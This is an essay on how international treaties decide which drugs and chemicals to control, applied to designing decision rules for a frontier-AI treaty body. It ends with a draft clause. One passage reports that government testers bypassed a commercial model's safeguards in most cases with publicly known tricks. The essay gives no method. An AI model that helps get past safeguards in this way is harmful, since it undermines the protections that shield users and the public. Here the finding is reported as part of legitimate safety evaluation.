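Two UN treaties control drugs. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis, among others, and the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covers drugs such as LSD and amphetamines. Each has four lists, called schedules, with different levels of control.

Any member state or the World Health Organization (WHO) can start the process of listing a drug under the UN drug treaties by notifying the UN Secretary-General. A WHO expert committee reviews the evidence on abuse, harm and medical use, and WHO sends a recommendation to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs. The UN's Economic and Social Council elects the Commission's 53 member states, but all the treaties' members have to follow its decisions, including more than a hundred states that had no vote on them.

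The voting rule depends on the treaty:

- **1961 Convention:** A simple majority of the members present and voting is enough, but the Commission can only accept or reject what WHO recommends.
- **1971 Convention:** A change needs two-thirds of all the members, or 36 of 53 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Commission has to accept WHO's medical and scientific findings, but it can also weigh economic, social and legal factors and choose a different schedule.

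The Commission's decisions of March 2026 show how much sooner controls begin under the 1961 Convention than under the 1971 Convention. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reports in *Three NPS placed under international control* (2026) that the Commission added two nitazenes, which are very strong synthetic opioids, under the 1961 Convention and one synthetic cannabinoid under the 1971 Convention. The Secretary-General notified states on 29 May. The dates in UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026) indicate that controls on the nitazenes began the same day and those on the cannabinoid on 25 November.

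Under the 1971 Convention, a state can opt out in part during those 180 days by declaring that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls. It must still apply a minimum, including some restrictions on trade. The 1961 Convention has no such clause. A state can ask the Economic and Social Council to review a decision under either treaty, but the decision normally stays in force during the review.

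The 1961 Convention also allows provisional control. While WHO is still assessing a substance, the Commission can require all member states to treat it as if it were already in Schedule I. The 1971 Convention only requires each state to consider provisional control.

The best-known vote concerned cannabis. WHO sent the Commission on Narcotic Drugs eight recommendations in January 2019, according to UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances*. In March 2020 the Commission postponed the vote until December, citing the recommendations' complexity in its *2020 CND DECISION 63-14* (2020). On 2 December it removed cannabis from Schedule IV, which has the strictest controls, after 59 years, according to UN News' *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful*. Cannabis remained in Schedule I, so the treaty still restricts it to medical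 and scientific use.

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV (*Deletion of cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV*, 2020). If one supporter had voted no, the vote would have been tied at 26 and the proposal would have failed. Under the 1971 Convention's rule, the proposal would have been nine votes short.

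The Commission rejected the other five recommendations it voted on, according to *Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on recommendations for cannabis*, a statement by the Australian government's Office of Drug Control. One of them would have deleted "extracts and tinctures of cannabis" from the 1961 treaty. WHO said this would remove a duplication without loosening any controls, but the recommendation lost by 24 votes to 27.

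Alliances between states seem to have mattered as much as the evidence. WOLA, a research and advocacy group, reports that Russia organised a bloc, including 15 voting members, against any change to the schedules. But politics doesn't explain every result. A proposal on cannabis preparations with traces of the intoxicating compound THC received only six votes, and Cannabis Law Report's *And the result of the vote?* attributes this to the proposal's ambiguous drafting.

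WHO can also prevent a vote. Bolivia had asked it to review the status of coca leaf, from which cocaine is made, and WHO recommended leaving it in Schedule I. WHO explains that the Commission had nothing to vote on in March 2026 because the recommendation meant no change. WOLA complains that the expert committee's conclusion had nothing to do with the evidence in its own review. Even if that criticism is unfair, the states that disagreed could not overrule the experts.

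Bolivia had already got around the treaty by leaving the 1961 Convention and rejoining in 2013 with a reservation that allows people in Bolivia to chew coca leaf. Objections from one-third of the member states would have blocked this, but only 15 states objected. Even when a treaty has no opt-out clause, states that are prepared to leave may therefore find a way around its rules.

The Commission has voted more often in recent years. *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), by IDPC, a network of drug policy groups, describes the end of the "Vienna consensus", the custom of adopting texts without a vote. Decisions on the schedules never depended on that custom, because both treaties have written voting rules.

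### Hazardous chemicals: consensus on every listing

The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 regulates trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides. Each member state decides whether to accept imports of a chemical on the convention's main list, Annex III, so listing a chemical doesn't ban it. Exporting states have to make sure their companies respect these import decisions.

The process usually starts when states from at least two of the convention's seven regions have reported that they banned or severely restricted a chemical. A developing country can also propose a pesticide that has caused harm under local conditions. The Chemical Review Committee, made up of 31 experts appointed by governments, checks each case against the convention's criteria. If the experts can't agree, they can adopt a recommendation by a two-thirds vote. The Conference of the Parties, in which every member state has a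 seat, then decides whether to list the chemical. Article 22 requires consensus, so a single state can block a listing.

This rule has kept chrysotile, or white asbestos, off the list since the conference first considered it in 2006. Chrysotile causes lung cancer, and builders in many countries still use it in roofing and cement. The other five forms of asbestos are already in Annex III. The experts had found that chrysotile met the criteria, but the conference did not list it at any of its ten meetings through 2025. Russia, Kazakhstan, India and Zimbabwe have all objected at various meetings, as did Canada until it dropped its opposition in 2012.

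At its latest meeting, in spring 2025, the conference listed the pesticide carbosulfan and a strong formulation of another pesticide, fenthion, but again failed to agree on chrysotile. Those two listings were slow too, as the conference had first discussed fenthion in 2015 and carbosulfan in 2017. The next meeting is due in 2027, so the conference can't list chrysotile until at least 21 years after its first attempt.

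Supporters of listing have tried to change the rules. Although the conference needs consensus to add a chemical, it can amend the convention itself by a three-quarters vote if all efforts to reach consensus fail. It did so in 2019 to adopt a procedure for dealing with states that break the rules. In 2023 a group of states that included Switzerland, Australia and Mali proposed a second list for chemicals that the experts had recommended but the conference could not agree on. The proposal did not get the three-quarters majority it needed, which suggests that a veto can be hard to remove from a treaty because enough states may want to keep it.

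In the meantime, the convention's rules for listed chemicals don't apply to chrysotile, though many states have banned it at home. A state can't opt out of a listing once the conference has adopted it, but it has little need to, because it could have blocked the listing and can still decide for itself what to import.

### Chemical weapons: lists beside a general ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals based on their purpose, because a chemist could design a new poison faster than states could add it to the convention's lists. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the lists and is legal for treating water, but using it to kill people is a violation.

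The convention also has three schedules of named chemicals and chemical families. These determine what states have to declare and what inspectors can check, so an unlisted chemical can be illegal to use as a weapon and still escape routine inspection. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, found only after the attacks in Syria that chlorine had been used as a weapon there.

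Any member state can propose a change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals. The OPCW's Director-General evaluates the proposal, and the 41-state Executive Council makes a recommendation, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. If the council recommends the change and no state objects within 90 days, it passes without a vote of the full membership. If any state objects, the conference of all members decides at its next session. The conference tries to reach consensus but can adopt the change with two-thirds of the votes cast. One state can therefore delay a listing but can't veto it. Changes normally take effect 180 days after the OPCW notifies states that they have passed, and no state can opt out.

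This procedure faced a difficult test after March 2018, when attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not on the schedules. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks, and the council recommended the change in January 2019. Russia put forward a rival proposal that also covered other chemicals. The full conference adopted the original proposal and a revised version of Russia's by consensus in November 2019. These were the first additions to the schedules since the convention took effect. They applied from 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack.

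The general ban made this delay much less harmful. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal on the day of the attack, and the listing added requirements for declarations and inspections. The new entries also cover families of related molecules, so a state can't escape them by changing a few atoms in a known agent.

### Speed, deadlock and opt-outs

The table compares the regimes, with separate rows for the two drug treaties because their rules differ so much.

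| Regime | Final decision | Speed in a recent case | If states disagree | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks | Consensus, based on a published formula | Two years from data to higher capital requirement | No tie-breaking rule, but the formula leaves little to dispute | Not needed, since the list has no legal force |
| Drugs, 1961 treaty | Simple majority of votes cast | Under 3 months from vote to controls (nitazenes) | The majority wins, and a tie changes nothing | None, short of leaving the treaty |
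| Drugs, 1971 treaty | Two-thirds of all 53 members | Over 8 months from vote to controls (synthetic cannabinoid) | No change without 36 votes | Partial, within 180 days |
| Hazardous chemicals | Consensus | No listing 19 years after the first attempt (chrysotile) | One state can block indefinitely | None, but each state controls its own imports |
| Chemical weapons | No objection, or two-thirds of votes cast | 20 months from proposal to effect (Novichoks) | The conference can vote, and the general ban applies meanwhile | None |

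The speeds aren't strictly comparable, because each is measured from a different starting point. The nitazene figure, for example, leaves out WHO's assessment, and the cannabis proposals took almost two years to go from WHO's recommendations to a vote.

### A model that belongs to one state's company

AI models are more like chrysotile than nitazenes, which nobody owns and few governments will defend, because the burdens of a listing fall on a few states while the benefits are spread among all of them. The developer's home state may also depend on the model for its economy or its armed forces. If every designation required consensus, the United States and China could each veto any decision about their own developers. States have blocked Rotterdam listings even though the duties that follow are light, so keeping duties light probably wouldn't prevent vetoes under an AI treaty either.

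The bank list shows that consensus can work if states agree on a method and then accept the names it produces. France and Japan accept a formula that raises their own banks' requirements because it also applies to their rivals' banks. An AI treaty would be a less even bargain. Most leading developers are in two countries, so most member states would be voting for duties that none of their own companies would face. The two main home states would have to accept those duties mainly to get the same restrictions on each other.

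The bank formula also relies on figures that supervisors can check against accounts. Compute totals come mostly from the developers, and benchmark scores depend on how testers run the tests, so a government that wanted to keep its developer off the list would have far more to dispute than one trying to keep a bank off.

The Basel rule that would be easiest to transfer to AI requires stronger proof from a home supervisor seeking leniency. A state that wants an exemption for its own company's model has both a motive to understate the danger and the best access to the evidence. The other half of the rule, which requires stronger proof from foreign authorities seeking stricter treatment, is riskier for AI. Foreign banking supervisors can look at published indicators, but foreign governments may be unable to test an unreleased model. If they had to meet a higher standard of proof without access,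 they could almost never succeed.

Access is a problem for expert assessment too. WHO can use published research and samples police have seized, and any well-equipped laboratory can analyse the same molecule. An international panel could test a public model as an ordinary customer, but it would need the developer or its home state to cooperate to test an internal one.

Slow listing is also a bigger problem for AI models than for chemicals. A nitazene listed in 2026 will be the same molecule in 2036, so a slow decision is still useful, but an AI developer would probably have replaced its model several times in the 20 months that the Novichok listing took. Listing a family instead of a single item, as the Novichok entries do, could partly solve this. For AI, an entry could cover a named model, its modified versions and any successor that is at least as capable.

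Every entry on the bank list lapses unless the next calculation confirms it, which is also useful for a fast-moving field. A yearly calculation based on old data would be too slow for AI, but a treaty body could rerun a formula whenever a developer reported a new model. This works well only for a standard that moves with the frontier, not for a fixed level of danger.

Provisional control under the 1961 Convention fits AI well, since a developer can publish a model's parameters long before an assessment is finished. But the cannabis votes suggest that if a simple majority could impose provisional duties, a bloc of states could use them to slow down a rival's developer. A few weeks' delay harms an AI company much more than it harms the maker of an established drug.

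A general rule alongside the list would cover dangerous models that haven't been listed yet. A test of capability would fit better than the Chemical Weapons Convention's test of purpose, because the developer of a general-purpose model usually has a legitimate purpose and the danger comes from what others do with the model or from the model's own behaviour. For example, a treaty could require safeguards for any model that gives substantial help with making weapons of mass destruction, whether or not it is listed. A developer could still claim not to know that its model qualified, which is also a weakness of the EU AI Act's coverage of undesignated models.

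The partial opt-out in the 1971 drug treaty would be the worst feature to copy. If one state declines to control a drug, the controls still apply in all the others. But an AI developer's home state is usually the only one that can inspect training runs, secure the model's parameters or stop a release, and it is also the state most likely to opt out. Other states could still refuse the model in their own markets, much as they can refuse a chemical under the Rotterdam Convention. That would put pressure on a company that sells access to its model but do little about a model that anyone can download.

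## Writing the decision rules for an international AI body

A treaty on frontier AI could borrow from any of these regimes, but most published proposals specify what to restrict in far more detail than how states would decide about a particular model. The fullest proposal is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group. MIRI expects that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task) with present methods, it will cause human extinction.

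### What the published proposals provide

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's figure and low enough to have made DeepSeek-V3 illegal. It would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models, because the parameters of many are already public and cannot be recalled. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed that limit by accident.

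An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its only initial members are the United States and China, and both must agree to every decision. A separate technical body can change the compute limits, but either country can veto the change. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately. That change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so either country can end an emergency restriction by withholding its approval.

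The agreement has no procedure for designating a model by capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. The technical body can still pause a monitored run, or a whole class of runs, if it finds worrying capabilities, which has much the same effect as a designation. It can also authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, which amounts to an exemption. But if a dangerous model took less than 10^22 FLOP to train, the body would have to lower the limit for everyone. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same limits and vetoes, and a conference version of the agreement followed in July.

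*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same compute limits but gives more states a vote. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. No state has a veto. Most decisions, including changes to the limits, need a simple majority, while exemptions for individual activities need two-thirds. This makes it harder to exempt one activity than to tighten the rules for all of them. It also leaves a loophole. If the treaty's technical staff proposed raising the limit for everyone, a simple majority could approve it, and the activity would then need no exemption.

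Other proposals leave more undecided. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four set compute limits, with bans starting at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and the other four focus on verification and set no limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips with built-in checks on their use, and limits on how many chips without such checks anyone may connect. An international body would follow the state of the art, but member states would have to renegotiate the limits continuously and reach "some form of consensus".

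The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, left the decision procedure open on purpose in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. The core of the procedure, quoted in *Total research transparency would be nice*, is that states would see each other's AI research, and if one disliked what another was doing, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". In one scene, Chinese regulators consider a new training method safe and American regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States.

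*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this sort of bargaining with a procedure. The deal would let each country destroy the other's computing capacity, and the critic doubts that either would accept that risk without knowing how they would settle smaller disputes. A reply from the plan's side defends the loose structure as a clear improvement on the present and invites better ideas. The critic suspects that the plan lacks a tie-breaking rule because one that suits either country will tend to be unacceptable to the other.

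### Who proposes, and whether the panel's findings bind

If any member state can propose a designation, the technical panel benefits from what foreign intelligence services know about unreleased models, but rivals could also harass a successful laboratory with complaints. If only the panel can open a case, harassment is harder, but the panel may never hear of the model. A drafter can let both member states and the panel open cases, and require the panel to dismiss weak requests within a week. Scher and colleagues provide a similar filter for suspected violations. Any state can raise a concern about another, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself.

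The next choice is how much the deciding body must defer to the panel. According to the notes to the book's draft treaty, leaders may hesitate to give technical experts so much power, while experts may not trust governments to resolve technical questions or keep up with the field.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an expert council that would decide when states can safely relax a compute limit. States might refuse to be bound by it because they weigh the risks differently, for example by caring more about mass unemployment and less about rogue AI, or because they are more or less cautious than the experts. Either way, they would see the council as a threat to their sovereignty. Finke's alternative is to ask the experts narrower questions that the states have agreed on beforehand.

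Designation suits a division of work between the panel and the council. The panel should decide factual questions, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended test network without human help, and its answers should bind the council. Governments will insist on deciding for themselves whether the model is "too dangerous", because that depends partly on values. The council could then reject a designation for economic or military reasons, but it would have to do so openly and could not deny a capability the panel had found. The 1971 drug treaty divides the work between WHO and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs in much the same way.

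### A council of fifteen

Suppose a council has 15 members and needs 10 votes to designate a model, with absences and abstentions counting as votes against. Any six states can block a designation, because only nine votes are left. The host state, where the developer is based, therefore needs five others to block it, and they can abstain without having to defend the model in public.

Suppose instead that the panel makes the designation and it stands unless 10 members vote against it. To overturn it, the host needs nine others to vote with it, so six states are enough to keep the designation. If each of the other 14 members had an independent 40% chance of siding with the host, the host would escape designation 72% of the time under the first rule and 6% of the time under the second. Real votes are not independent, because allies tend to vote together, but the gap is so large that the choice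 of rule will often matter more than the evidence.

The effect is different for exemptions. Suppose a permanent member of the council wants an exemption for its own national laboratory, whose new model exceeds the compute figure. If an exemption needs 10 votes, the state has to win over nine other members. If the panel favours the exemption and its recommendation stands unless 10 members reject it, the state needs only five others to join it in not rejecting the exemption.

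| Panel's finding | Votes the host needs if the council must approve by 10 votes | Votes the host needs if the finding stands unless 10 reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Designate the model | 6, to block it | 10, to overturn it |
| Exempt the model | 10, to obtain it | 6, to keep it |

The totals include the host's own vote. A rule that lets a powerful state keep an exemption with five other votes is dangerous, because such a state has many ways to influence a small group of experts, from funding their institutes to choosing what they see. The safest combination uses the second rule for designations and the first for exemptions, so that the state that wants lighter rules needs 10 votes in both cases.

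This asymmetry also exists because missing a dangerous model does more harm than wrongly designating a harmless one, and because it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A biased panel could still burden a harmless laboratory, and the laboratory's government would need nine allies to stop it. A right of appeal and a yearly review reduce that harm, and the burden of providing them is much smaller than the harm from a missed danger.

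If states refuse to let designations stand automatically, a simple majority is the obvious compromise. A designation would then need eight votes, so the host would need seven other states to block it, instead of five. But if states can designate without the panel's support, any eight of them could target a rival. The council should therefore act only on the panel's recommendation, whatever majority is required.

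Excluding the host from the vote changes little. If a designation needs 10 votes, five other states can block it whether or not the host votes, because only 9 of the 14 non-host states are left to support it. Setting the requirement at two-thirds of eligible states doesn't help, since two-thirds of 14 also rounds up to 10. Exclusion matters only where the host has to collect votes, because it then needs ten allies instead of nine. A drafter can therefore let the host vote and ask for something more valuable in return, such as proper access to the model.

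### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

The second rule is a weaker form of what trade lawyers call reverse or negative consensus. When one member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of experts hears the case and writes a report. The report becomes binding once the Dispute Settlement Body, in which every member has a seat, adopts it. That body normally decides by consensus, under Article 2.4 of the dispute rules on EUR-Lex. However, it adopts a panel report within 60 days unless a party appeals or the members agree by consensus not to adopt it. Rejecting a report would require the winning side's agreement, so adoption is practically automatic.

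Under the trade agreement that the WTO replaced in 1995, the losing side in a dispute could veto the report against it. *Arrested Norm Development* recounts that in 1988 the European Economic Community, a party to that agreement, admitted that this might seem "illogical". An AI council that required consensus for each designation would give the host state the same veto.

Full reverse consensus in a council of 15 would require all 15 members to reject a designation. A single rival could defeat the host's objection by holding out, and the council could almost never correct a bad mistake by the panel. Requiring 10 votes gives the council a realistic way to overturn such a mistake. But in MIRI's two-member council, full reverse consensus might be the better choice. The panel's designation of an American model would stand unless China joined the United States in rejecting it, and its designation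 of a Chinese model would stand unless the United States joined China. The panel would break the tie, so neither country would have to give third states the deciding vote.

The WTO also shows how a state can get around reverse consensus. Members still appointed Appellate Body judges by ordinary consensus, which let the United States block new appointments until, in December 2019, the body had too few judges to hear a case. A losing government could then keep a panel's report from becoming binding by appealing it, because no one could hear the appeal. An AI treaty should let experts stay in office until someone replaces them, and it should fill vacancies by lot from a list that the members have already approved.

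The European Union has used a softer version since 2011 for fines on eurozone governments with excessive deficits. A fine recommended by the Commission takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it within ten days. When Spain and Portugal faced such fines in 2016, the Commission recommended cancelling them. A reversed vote makes a recommendation harder for governments to block, but they can still pressure whoever writes it. Panel members should therefore serve a single fixed term and publish their individual votes.

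### Silence, interim duties and deadlines

Every decision procedure needs a default for when nobody decides, and MIRI's agreement and the book's draft treaty set opposite defaults. Under the MIRI agreement, by Scher and colleagues, a training run above 10^22 FLOP can't start until both countries' inspectors approve it in writing. Under the book's draft, a declared run can go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes, although states can appeal against excessive delay.

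Delay causes different problems depending on the default. If work needs explicit approval, a slow or hostile inspector can stop harmless work indefinitely. If work is approved automatically when the agency doesn't respond, an overloaded agency approves runs it has never examined. For a hybrid trigger, the simplest default is to keep the legal position that the evidence so far supports. A model above the compute threshold stays covered until the council exempts it. A model below the threshold is not covered until the panel makes a finding, and after that it is covered unless the council overturns the finding in time.

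Deadlines should be short and few. If the panel has 7 days to screen a request and 30 days to test the model, and the council has 14 days to object, the procedure takes 51 days. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 1.3 in that time, compared with 6.6 over the length of the European Commission's investigation of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Thirty days is too short to establish everything a model can do, but it should be enough to test for a few abilities that the treaty lists in advance.

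A developer could publish the model's parameters as early as the second of the 51 days, and nobody could reverse that. Interim duties should prevent only irreversible steps like this. The host state would have to ensure that the developer secured the parameters and released the model no more widely than before, but existing customers could keep using it.

A rival could abuse even these limited duties by filing a new request whenever the last one expired. Only the panel should therefore impose them, once it has accepted a case, and it should not accept a second case on the same evidence. If the panel misses its own deadline, the interim duties should end unless the host has refused access to the model. Without this exception, every host would have a reason to obstruct the panel.

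### Appeals, opt-outs and withdrawal

The rules should allow appeals on two grounds: that the panel broke its own procedure or that its test was unsound. Duties should continue during an appeal, as they did for TikTok. Three experts could hear the appeal. The treaty's staff would choose them by lot from the approved list, excluding nationals of the host state and of the state that requested the designation. A full international court would be more independent, but its judges would know less about AI, and states would probably take years to agree on whom to appoint.

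Opt-outs matter much more for some states than for others. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country, as long as its members control the advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. So a country with no large data centres could decline some obligations without much harm. The drafter should forbid opt-outs for decisions about a model that the state itself hosts, because no other state can carry out those duties.

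A state that can't opt out may withdraw from the treaty instead. MIRI would require 12 months' notice, during which the other members could act to ensure that the departing state doesn't keep the capacity to build superintelligence. Finke recommends four months, because members may need to leave quickly if an outsider starts to catch up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements, roughly 28% of which had notice periods of four months or less.

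For a designation rule, the longer period is better. With four months' notice, a government that lost a vote could give notice the next day, and its laboratory would no longer be bound by about the time its next model was ready. Finke's worry could justify a shorter period for one event only, such as evidence that a non-member is about to train a model above the limit. Governments could still dispute whether that event had occurred. North Korea built nuclear weapons even though the United Nations doesn't recognise its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits their spread.

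### Secret evidence and models run by states

The best evidence for a designation may be too dangerous to circulate. To prove that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the panel might have to show the council the instructions. Other evidence may reveal trade secrets or an intelligence source. Scher and colleagues deal with this by keeping test details secret by default. The technical body can give states a summary, and its head can release more if that might reduce the chance of human extinction.

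Secrecy also affects the vote, because a government that hasn't seen the evidence will often abstain. If a designation needs 10 votes, each abstention helps the host, which therefore has a strong reason to keep the evidence secret. If the designation stands unless 10 members reject it, abstentions help the panel, and the host has a reason to show the members more. Each council member could also send one security-cleared expert to read the full file in a guarded room, to protect the host from a panel that is hiding weak evidence.

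Testing is harder still when the panel can't get the model's parameters (weights). Testers using an ordinary interface may discover a dangerous ability, but they can't retrain the model to bring out a hidden one. A panel with only this access can therefore support designating the model but not exempting it.

The panel can test a model without taking a copy away, which matters because few governments would hand their best model to an international body. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, officials of the technical body test models at its own facilities or at monitored data centres, and other states get no access to a model they didn't train. Inspectors reviewing a planned run can examine the code and data on site but can't remove any storage device. The same arrangement could allow further training for testing, with the host's engineers operating the machines and the panel choosing the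 tests.

When a government runs its own model, the state is both the developer and the authority that should enforce the decision, a problem that national laws mostly avoid. If the model belongs to a military laboratory, the state may not even admit that it exists. Financial conditions don't work for such laboratories, so the treaty has to rely on compute and capability. It should apply both criteria "whoever runs the model", and the list of covered models should have a confidential part. Otherwise a government would have to choose between revealing a secret project and breaking the treaty, and most would break it.

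Computing records could give inspectors some evidence without exposing the model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job on their chips, classify the jobs by purpose and publish the share of compute used for each purpose, with an independent auditor checking the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes its models more capable and 19% for serving customers. The proposal is designed for companies, but inspectors could use similar logs to detect a large training run in a ministry's data centre. The logs are useful only if inspectors know about all the chips. Scher and colleagues would require states to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and to update the register at least every 90 days.

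The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hundreds of intrusive inspections of each other's missile sites under the START I treaty of 1991. Those inspectors were counting large objects whose purpose nobody disputed, but an AI inspector would need to see code, data and test results that could help a rival build the same model. Governments will therefore probably agree to inspections of their chips long before they agree to tests of their best models.

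### What joint testing has shown

Governments have some experience of testing models together. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the American and British AI safety institutes signed the first formal partnership in April 2024, promising to share test data and to work together on trying to provoke harmful behaviour from models. Singapore signed an agreement with Britain that November, and Canada followed in June 2025.

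The American and British institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The American testers could bypass Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases with publicly known tricks. These tests showed that two governments can examine a company's model and agree on a public report. Separately, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results.

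If even friendly institutes get different scores from the same downloadable model, a host state that wants to dispute a designation can find a method that produces a lower one. The treaty should therefore require the panel to fix the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the passing level before testing begins, so that the parties don't argue about the method after seeing the score.

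Joint testing so far has been voluntary and has involved governments that already share intelligence or have close relations. No joint test by American and Chinese government institutes appears to be public. None of the joint tests led to a binding decision, so no government has yet had to accept a result that restricted its own leading company.

### Would states accept only a fixed figure?

Sceptics can argue that distrust between the United States and China rules out any trigger more complicated than a numerical threshold. At their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* adds that China would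 regard any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control, which it distrusts. Two governments that disagree about what their talks are for are unlikely to agree on whether a particular model is dangerous.

A fixed figure avoids that argument. Scher and colleagues note that treaties often use numerical limits because states can interpret words differently. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Finke describes a trade-off between how accurately a condition reflects the risk and how easily states can verify it. A compute figure is much easier to verify than a judgment about capability, and it gives no foreign expert power over a country's laboratories.

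A fixed compute limit becomes looser every year as training gets more efficient. Scher and colleagues would slow this by banning research into better training methods, using interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. That is far more intrusive than letting a panel test a few models. States that reject designation because they want a simple treaty would have to choose between policing research and letting the limit become ineffective.

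Numerical thresholds don't prevent disputes either. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took effect only in 1990, 16 years after it was signed, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to verify the size of an underground explosion. Compute totals will cause similar disputes, for example about synthetic data and chips that inspectors haven't found.

How much control states would give up depends on how much danger they see. Finke ranks accuracy above both sovereignty and ease of verification, but only on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and then signed two agreements within a year, but China has had no comparable experience.

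There are some signs of common ground between the U.S. and China. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) points to China's AI safety institute, founded in June 2025, whose leaders include scientists who have warned about superhuman AI. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their September dialogue to establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. A technical panel would need an agreed definition. Still, statements by scientists and think tanks are weak evidence of what either government would sign.

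The sceptics' objections probably hold for a first treaty but not for a lasting one. A drafter could make the compute figure binding from the start and limit designation to light duties for the first two years, such as protecting the model's parameters and sharing test results. States would then see how the panel behaves before its findings could impose heavier duties on them. The treaty should still include the full procedure and its starting date from the outset, because adding the procedure later would require the agreement of the states that had benefited from its absence.

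### A model clause

The clause below assumes a council of 15 members. Annex 1 contains the compute figure, and Annex 2 lists dangerous abilities with a test and a passing level for each.

1. This treaty covers every model trained with more than the figure in Annex 1, whoever runs it. The host state must notify the panel before training starts.
2. The panel reviews the figure every year. A lower figure takes effect after 30 days unless 10 council members reject it. A higher figure needs 10 votes in favour.
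3. Any member state may ask the panel to examine a model below the figure, and the panel may also act on its own. It must accept or dismiss a request within 7 days.
4. Once the panel accepts a case, the host state must keep the model's parameters secure and prevent any wider release until the case ends.
5. The panel has 30 days to decide whether the model has an ability listed in Annex 2. If the panel finds one, the treaty covers the model unless 10 council members vote against this within 14 days. If the panel makes no finding in time, the case ends.
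6. If the host state refuses the access needed for a test, the panel must find that the model has the ability in question.
7. A host state may request an exemption for any covered model. It must let the panel test the model on site, including with further training. The exemption needs the panel's recommendation and 10 votes, and it expires after one year. If the council does not vote, the model stays covered.
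8. The host state may speak and vote. Each council member may send one cleared expert to read the secret evidence.
9. A host state may appeal within 30 days to three experts drawn by lot. Its duties continue during the appeal. Panel members and appeal experts stay in office until their successors start work.
10. No state may opt out of a decision about a model it hosts. A state that withdraws from the treaty must give 12 months' notice and keep all its duties until the notice ends.
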